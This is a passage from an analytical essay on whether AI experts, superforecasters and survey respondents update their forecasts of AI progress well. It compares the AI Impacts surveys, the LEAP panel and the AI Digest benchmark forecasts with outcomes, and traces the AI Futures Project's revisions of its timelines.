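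Neglect of public evidence is therefore one of several possible explanations, and the published averages don't show which is correct. AI Impacts could easily find out by first asking each respondent whether any system has already done the task. If AI has clearly done it, respondents who say no have missed public evidence, and those who say yes but still give a date ten years away have misread the question.

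### The mathematics forecast

In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, around 2040. They expected it to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other kind. In a 2025 survey of other experts, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%.

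In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven problems. On 6 October it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that the announcement mentions "future releases". According to The Next Web, the collection includes partial results related to two more of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture. The Riemann result narrows down where certain numbers can lie, and the Hodge result proves the conjecture for one class of objects.

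Many of the manuscripts include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to read the collection, and referees can take years to review a major proof. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding a prize. It is too early to say that AI has met the harder milestone. AI is more likely to have met the easier one, publishable theorems, because that requires only a few of the 722 manuscripts to be correct and good enough for a top journal.

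Suppose both milestones turn out to have been met in 2026. A forecaster who gave the harder one a 50% chance within 27 years, with the same chance each year until it was met, would have given it about a 7% chance within the first three years. The same calculation gives about 9% for publishable theorems. Those misses would be bad but not absurd, and because the two milestones are so closely related, they would count as little more than one miss.

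They also would not show that the researchers had under-updated. In October 2023 the best published systems could solve some school contest problems but still got many wrong, and little in the public record suggested that research mathematics was close. The researchers seem to have misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. They expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could prove new theorems, perhaps because far more people can do the wiring.

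### New respondents each time

The series cannot show whether any individual under-updated, because it does not track the same people over time. Commenting in *2022 AI expert survey results*, a co-author of the 2022 survey described it as putting the old questions to "a mostly-new set of humans". The field also grew quickly. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had not yet started in theirs when AI Impacts ran its first survey. If younger researchers expect HLMI sooner, the average date will move earlier as they join, even if nobody changes their mind. The average could also stay the same while individuals revise their forecasts, if the newcomers are more sceptical than the people they replace.

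The results also depend on who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. But the leading AI companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, and Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think those companies' staff are probably under-represented. If employees who see new systems early also expect HLMI early, having too few of them in the sample makes the published date too late, and the error grows with each survey.

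Changes in the sample are unlikely to explain the 13-year jump in 2023. AI Impacts widened its invitations that year from two conferences to six publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The largest difference they report between groups is by place of study. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if the sample had gone from including none of these people to including only them, that would account for only about 11 of the 13 years. The form of the question cannot explain the jump either, since even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years reported in 2022.

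Most of the jump was probably a change of mind, and many of the 2022 respondents would probably have given earlier dates if AI Impacts had asked them again 14 months later. But the averages don show how much the evidence should have changed their forecasts. The 2047 average could have come from a panel that revised half as much as it should have, or from one that overreacted to ChatGPT.

Asking the same people again would help. A separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues included a matched panel whose answers could be compared with those from 2016. AI Impacts could create a larger panel by inviting the 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024 to forecast dates for the same milestones again, without seeing their old answers until they finish.

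## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has been asking the same people five or six forecasting questions about AI about once a month since June 2025. It plans to continue this project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

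The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and adds prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. The institute shows participants the latest known figure for a question when there is one.

Unlike AI Impacts, the institute surveys the same people each time, so it can calculate how much each person's answer changed. Some experts still drop out. The second survey was finished by 23% fewer experts than the first, but the number fell only another 4% for the third.

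People with strong views may also be more willing to join. Of the experts invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism and 18% worked for a leading AI company. Among those who answered the first survey, the shares were 28% and 8%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. If inside knowledge of AI companies made a large difference, the industry group's forecasts should have differed from the others, although only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Individual experts disagreed much more than these groups did. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

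### The same question nine months apart

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be to society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for one of the century, such as electricity, level 9 for one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 for a change that defines an epoch, such as the rise of humans. Panelists divide their probability among the levels, which gives each person an expected level.

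The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is larger than it sounds, because a forecaster who raises her expected level by that much has to move 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, for instance from "as important as electricity" to "as important as agriculture". The average superforecaster moved the equivalent of 39 points.

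The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. One point is the distance between electricity and agriculture on the scale, so all of these participants could have moved half a point and still been counted in that 74%.

The other 26% are harder to explain. Of all respondents, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels, more than twice the superforecasters' average rise and more than four times the experts'. All of these people could read the same benchmark scores and company news, so public evidence alone is unlikely to explain why so many moved in opposite directions. Some may have had private reasons. Others probably answered hastily on one of the two occasions, since few people could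 divide their probability among these levels the same way twice, nine months apart.

We can't say whether the average should have risen by more than 0.20, because the question concerns AI's effect on society, which may depend only loosely on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey in which panelists assumed rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes this scenario as one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Someone who expects such capable machines to raise annual growth by about three percentage points shouldn't revise her forecast for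 2040 much when a benchmark score jumps.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. They had expected less from AI, so the same news should have surprised them more. They may also have moved towards the experts' answers, which the institute had published in November 2025. If so, they were using the kind of public evidence that, according to Gemmi and Valchev, economic forecasters neglect.

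With only one revision per person, nobody can yet run Nordhaus's test, which looks for successive revisions in the same direction. A third round would make it possible, but 264 people reacting to the same nine months of news provide far fewer than 264 independent observations. The institute could partly solve this by checking whether people who moved up more than the rest of the panel in the second round did so again in the third. Even then, careless answers would hide some of the effect, because someone who accidentally rated AI too high in the second round would tend to come back down in the next.

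### What the AGI dates measure

The institute reports no earlier answers to its AGI question, so the medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters can't show whether anyone updated. Its posts on the next two surveys, the second of which closed on 7 July 2026, give no new dates for AGI.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A single occupation where AI fell short could therefore delay AGI under this definition for years after AI had taken over most office work. A footnote to the institute's post instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard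 of skill but doesn't require success in every occupation.

The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. For someone with the experts' median answers, a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is a 40% chance overall, and a 75% chance by 2065 is a 60% chance overall. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2057, so 2050 is several years too early to be the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not.

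Differences between surveys can be as large as any plausible revision to a forecast. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 put HLMI in 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts' date for AGI, even though HLMI sounds harder to reach because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

Also, panelists were forecasting when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the other panelists will take three years to accept it should answer 2048.

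The institute asked a similar question in the first survey. It described three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of that year that each one best matched events. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two are different.

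Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

So a panelist who answers 36% may believe the chance is only 23%, and one who answers 23% may believe it is much lower. It is also unclear whether people answered the question as written. One superforecaster admitted he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

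The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking the question this way because it can check a prediction about the panel in 2030, even if people still disagree then about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. That seems fair, because the benchmark forecasts don't depend on it, but the 23% can't be used to measure the experts' timelines.

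Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who thinks such robots are unlikely by 2030 has no slower scenario to choose, and reading the slow one may lead her to expect more progress than she otherwise would. If that happened, the panel expected even slower progress before reading the scenarios than its answers suggest.

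### Short-range forecasts and what happened

The panel's forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and use at work are easier to judge. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of them with later events. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Quantity and date | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
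| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems like those a doctoral student might spend several days on. The best score was 19% when the panel made its first forecasts, and the median expert expected it to rise by about ten percentage points a year. About 23% of experts thought AI would reach 90% by the end of 2030, and it did so more than four years before then.

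Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so the 94% score may not be on exactly the same test the panel was forecasting. But the panel's forecasts were already too low before the correction. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts, and AI reached 40% a year before that date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from November and December 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute learned that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The panel had seen much of that autumn's progress when it made these forecasts, so inexperience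 explains this underestimate less well than it does the one for FrontierMath.

The institute gives GPT-5.2's score as 33%, while Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. A commenter on the institute's post said the hard set had only 15 problems. If so, 33% is five problems and 53% is eight, so the scores may differ by only three problems. They may also come from different quarterly sets. The panel's forecast was too low in either case.

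With so few problems, luck also matters. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. It would solve at least eight less than one time in 1,000. The panel was forecasting the best score by any model, which makes a score of five by luck more likely. The reader added that when the institute asked the question, no model had solved more than one problem, but the leading models had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. Even so, a forecast of 14% meant that the best model would solve about two problems after another year of research.

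A forecaster can expect a benchmark to fall soon without thinking that AGI is close. In the panel's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters didn't think this would mean much. They noted that the test has many questions about weather, sports and finance, where AI can draw on plentiful data, and that with so many systems taking it, one may eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells superforecasters' services, but it is quoting the panelists' own explanations. People who hold this view have a coherent reason to revise their AGI dates only slightly after a surprising score.

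The revenue forecast was less mistaken than the benchmark forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. If the superforecasters made their forecast around the start of 2026, their figure of $90 billion implied that revenue would triple again, as it had in 2024. Revenue reached that figure about five months early.

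Most of the error about AI at work probably came from the survey itself. The institute had told panelists that generative AI was assisting 2% of US work hours in November 2024, a figure based on an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A panelist who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 thought use would double. Doubling the revised starting figure gives about 8%, well above the 5.7% that Todd reports. The panel may have expected AI use to grow faster than it did, even though its forecast was too low. However, the revised range is too wide to establish how much use grew, if at all.

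### The time-horizon forecast

When the institute asked in April and May 2026 how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year, it told panelists that the best result so far was 1.5 hours. From 20 April, when the survey opened, to the end of the year is about 8.4 months, so a steady trend gives

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling time of seven months gives about 3.4 hours, and a doubling time of four months gives about 6.4 hours. The medians, 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, matched the slower trend almost exactly.

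METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months, based on AI systems released since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of the same horizon since 2024 at 89 days. Applying either figure to the 80% horizon assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time of the 80% horizon directly, at 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would double exactly twice by the end of the year, to six hours, which was Todd's forecast.

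The AI Security Institute's estimate came too late for most panelists to use. But METR had published the 89-day figure in January, and Kokotajlo had moved to a four-month doubling time in early 2026, so anyone following the subject could have known that progress had probably sped up.

The model that reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May was a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, presumably because he counts from the model's release rather than METR's announcement. The record had doubled within 18 days of the survey's opening, but AI progress hadn't necessarily become that fast. The record jumps whenever METR adds a better model, and the survey happened to open just before a large jump.

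The panel's answers are consistent with forecasters relying on the older trend and giving too little weight to newer public evidence, but they don't prove it, because panelists could have reached the same number in other ways. A panelist who knew about the four-month trend but thought it might soon stall could sensibly have chosen something between 1.5 and 6.4 hours. Another may have done no calculation and guessed that the 1.5 hours she was shown would slightly more than double.

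Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, and their median answers were later than the older trend implies. With a doubling every seven months, that trend would take the horizon from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours in September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If the experts' two medians described one person's beliefs, that person would expect the horizon to grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours by the end of 2030, doubling about every 39 months. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 20 months.

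So the experts' answers imply that progress would become more than five times slower than the older trend, just after METR had found that it was speeding up. They may have expected shortages of money, electricity or computing power, which could slow AI a great deal. Some of the difference may also come from the form of the questions, since one asked for a number of hours and the other for a year. But if panelists meant both answers, their forecast for eight hours is better evidence that they under-weighted public information than their forecast for the end of 2026, because even METR's slower trend would have reached eight hours earlier than they predicted.

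The institute could learn more by asking again when AI will reach eight hours. Starting from the Mythos result, even a seven-month doubling time leads to eight hours by about February 2027. An expert who relied on the older trend should now give a date close to that. One who still answers 2030 should be able to say what she expects to slow AI down.

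## The AI Digest survey, where benchmark forecasts were close

Another group of forecasters came much closer on benchmarks than the LEAP panel. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, collected forecasts of five benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and several other quantities for the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) recall in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that many people were then asking whether AI progress was hitting a wall. Most of the group's median benchmark forecasts were not well below the scores that AI reached, as we would expect them to be if AI forecasters in general gave too little weight to public evidence.

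### Who answered

The 421 respondents were self-selected. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and some probably took part because forecasters they followed had shared their answers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI. Four-fifths of those, or more than half of all respondents, had five years or less.

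Half of the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey's definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, so it is easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition, which researchers expected to be met in 2042. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

### Five benchmarks

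| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
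| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On METR's RE-Bench, the starting code given to an AI system scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert can score more than 1. Two of the benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, about three weeks after the survey opened.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were 13 and 20 points too low. Epoch AI originally described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, based on an outcome of 66.3% that it later corrected.

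The outcomes are less precise than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and two other leading models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from partly different tests.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On RE-Bench, those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contains the outcome, were the most likely to have extrapolated from past rates of improvement. Those with lower forecasts mostly gave little reason, and one called their forecast "a naive guess". Those with higher forecasts argued that AI companies would train their models hard on problems of this kind, where a program can quickly check whether a change has helped. Some forecast more than about 1.8, which the survey's background material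 implied was the maximum.

On Cybench, some respondents said that the tasks looked hard, and did not use the trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would bring more scrutiny. The starting score that Binksmith and colleagues gave everyone was also out of date. They later learned that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, ten points higher. If the median respondent had expected the same gain from the correct starting score, the forecast would have been 72%, which would have removed half of the error. That half arose because neither the organisers nor, presumably, most respondents had seen the institute's public result.

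Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, even though some of them started from a score of 55% when higher scores were already available. They argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks and that companies compete for high scores on this benchmark. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were broadly right and found it puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated scores on this benchmark. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

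Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and over a third did so for each question. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the outcome, and for Cybench 70% did. The average may include an OSWorld figure from before the correction. By this standard, the respondents did better than the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose ranges for inflation were too narrow.

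### Before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because it mixed forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. Among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, the median was about 30 points too low, so roughly 10%. Among those who answered afterwards, it was about 10 points too high, so roughly 50%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 afterwards.

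The two separate medians are more useful than the combined one for judging how people update. Each person answered only once, so the survey contains no individual revisions. But the two groups came from much the same audience, and the main difference between them was that one had seen o3's results. Those results raised the median by about 40 points, when in hindsight about 30 would have been right. This is over-updating, but it is a single outcome, and people who answered late may have differed in other ways.

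The later group may have overshot because it started from a score that was too high. It had seen o3's score of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation, and forecast roughly double that. Epoch AI, which measured the final result, gave o3 about 18.7% by its own method. Doubling 18.7% gives 37%, a little below the outcome, so respondents may have judged the pace of progress about right.

The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey also admits to over-reacting to o3. In May 2025 the analyst predicted that the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

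### Revenue, biological risk and public concern

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two the total for the year. The rest were vague about which they meant. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple, so misreading the question probably wasn't the main reason the median forecast was too low.

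The forecasters started from an outdated figure. The organisers gave them $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure. Applying the same multiple to Epoch AI's estimate gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains somewhat less than half of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

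Cotra, who finished third overall, had forecast about $17 billion. She explains on Planned Obsolescence that she first blamed her error on confusing annualised with total revenue. She then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' figure by the growth she expected, which would have given the same forecast for either kind of revenue. She was surprised to have been far too pessimistic about revenue, because she had been too optimistic about most of the benchmarks.

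Of all the results in this survey, the revenue forecast looks most like under-weighted public evidence, because a careful reader of the background material given to every respondent could have done better. That material listed OpenAI's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $100 million in September 2023, with a projection of $1 billion for the end of 2024. Extending both growth rates to December 2025 gives about $25 billion. A respondent could reasonably have gone lower, because companies rarely keep growing that fast, but only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome.

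The same question appeared on Metaculus, where people can revise their forecasts. In February 2025 the median of seven forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's. Metaculus later showed an estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 forecasters. The estimate had moved almost all the way to the outcome, but company revenue figures published during the year would have made updating much easier.

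For biological risk, respondents forecast how OpenAI would rate its own models on the scale it used at the time, which ran from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. It did, which is not very surprising for an event given a 30% chance. A model could earn the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a threat. Many respondents argued that the first would be difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they were wrong not to expect the second.

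The organisers had to use some judgement to score this question, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would be unable to resolve it, but they later counted it as a yes. Respondents did better on hacking and model autonomy. They gave 60% and 65% chances that those ratings would rise from low to medium, and both rose.

The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. A few people forecast more than 5%, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market. So the forecasters were not cautious about everything, although they did underestimate how soon customers would pay for AI.

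### Earlier and later timelines

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, but the AI Futures Project calls it naive to infer from this that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. A comparison within the survey shows why.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy score on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for people with later dates (higher is better). That difference is tiny, since scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

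Since both groups predicted the benchmarks about equally well, the results give little reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI. The group with the later date may have thought benchmarks were a poorer guide to when HLMI would arrive.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion. Because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. Too few respondents gave dates close to the LEAP experts' 2050 to show how well people with that view forecast.

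Selection may explain part of the group's success. People who expect HLMI within five or ten years tend to forecast large gains on benchmarks, and 2025 was a year of large gains. If progress had stalled, the same forecasts would have been too high. We can't tell from one year whether the respondents weighed the evidence well or were biased toward expecting fast progress.

A one-year forecast is also much easier than a long one, because errors about the rate of progress have little time to grow. Suppose a forecaster thinks that time horizons double every seven months when they really double every four. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 86 after five. Forecasters can therefore be accurate about December 2025 and still be far off about 2030. But the short horizon can't fully explain why the survey's benchmark forecasts were close, since the LEAP panel's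 one-year forecasts were too low.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The new questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. They resolve at the end of December, so the group's forecasts have no final scores yet.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold have bet on some of the same questions. In March 2026, the odds on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172 on that index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The odds on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a doubling time of just under four months. The traders may not be the people who took the survey, so these odds don't show what the respondents expected.

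Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 in January, and several already look too low. She expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. She raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

She forecast that the three companies' annualised revenue would be $110 billion in December 2026. She described this as about a fivefold rise, matching her best guess for 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold rise would have brought revenue to about $150 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had almost reached $110 billion by August, without counting xAI. Epoch AI cautions that the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes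 Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's.

She also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not. By 13 August, AI had solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game at roughly a ten-year-old's pace, both on her "probable" list. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought unlikely. Overall, she judged that such milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). She scored the predictions herself, with help from two AI models, and they disagreed about whether AI could yet plan a child's birthday party.

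## Forecasters who publish their revisions

Few forecasters publicly revisit their old predictions, as Cotra did. The AI Futures Project does so every few months and gives dates and reasons from named people, so readers can follow each member's changes. The series begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. A scenario describes one detailed course of events, and its dates need not be its authors' median forecasts.

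### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The group forecasts three milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The table gives median dates only for the Automated Coder.

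| Forecaster | End of 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

During 2025, both forecasters moved their dates for AGI later. Their year-end dates came with a new forecasting model, so part of the change may be due to the model rather than the news.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April revision. METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed, and newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, privately and publicly, that AI would soon automate AI research.

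Kokotajlo's other reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he required by two-thirds. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brings the milestone forward by about six months, more than a third of his April revision.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their August changes as slight, though Kokotajlo's median moved by more than half a year. They had come to doubt that anyone could say what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so they added two other methods, one of which uses AI companies' revenue. The one they prefer uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form:

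months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. His overall median was earlier because it combined several methods in a fuller model.

The five-month doubling time was a compromise. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After adjusting for one unusually strong model, the group calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a longer one partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. With 3.5 months, the formula gives November 2027 instead of May 2028. Gemmi and Valchev found that economic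 forecasters give their peers' views too little weight, but Kokotajlo moved half a year away from a published number towards his peers' views. He had some reason to do so, because employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's trial did.

The group also compares *AI 2027* with events. In April it judged that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August it put the figure at 70% to 90%. The group is grading its own work, and the figures depend on which predictions it counts.

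The members disagreed even though they shared the same data and model. In August, Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029, between his colleagues' medians. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave them untested.

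### METR's study of Anthropic

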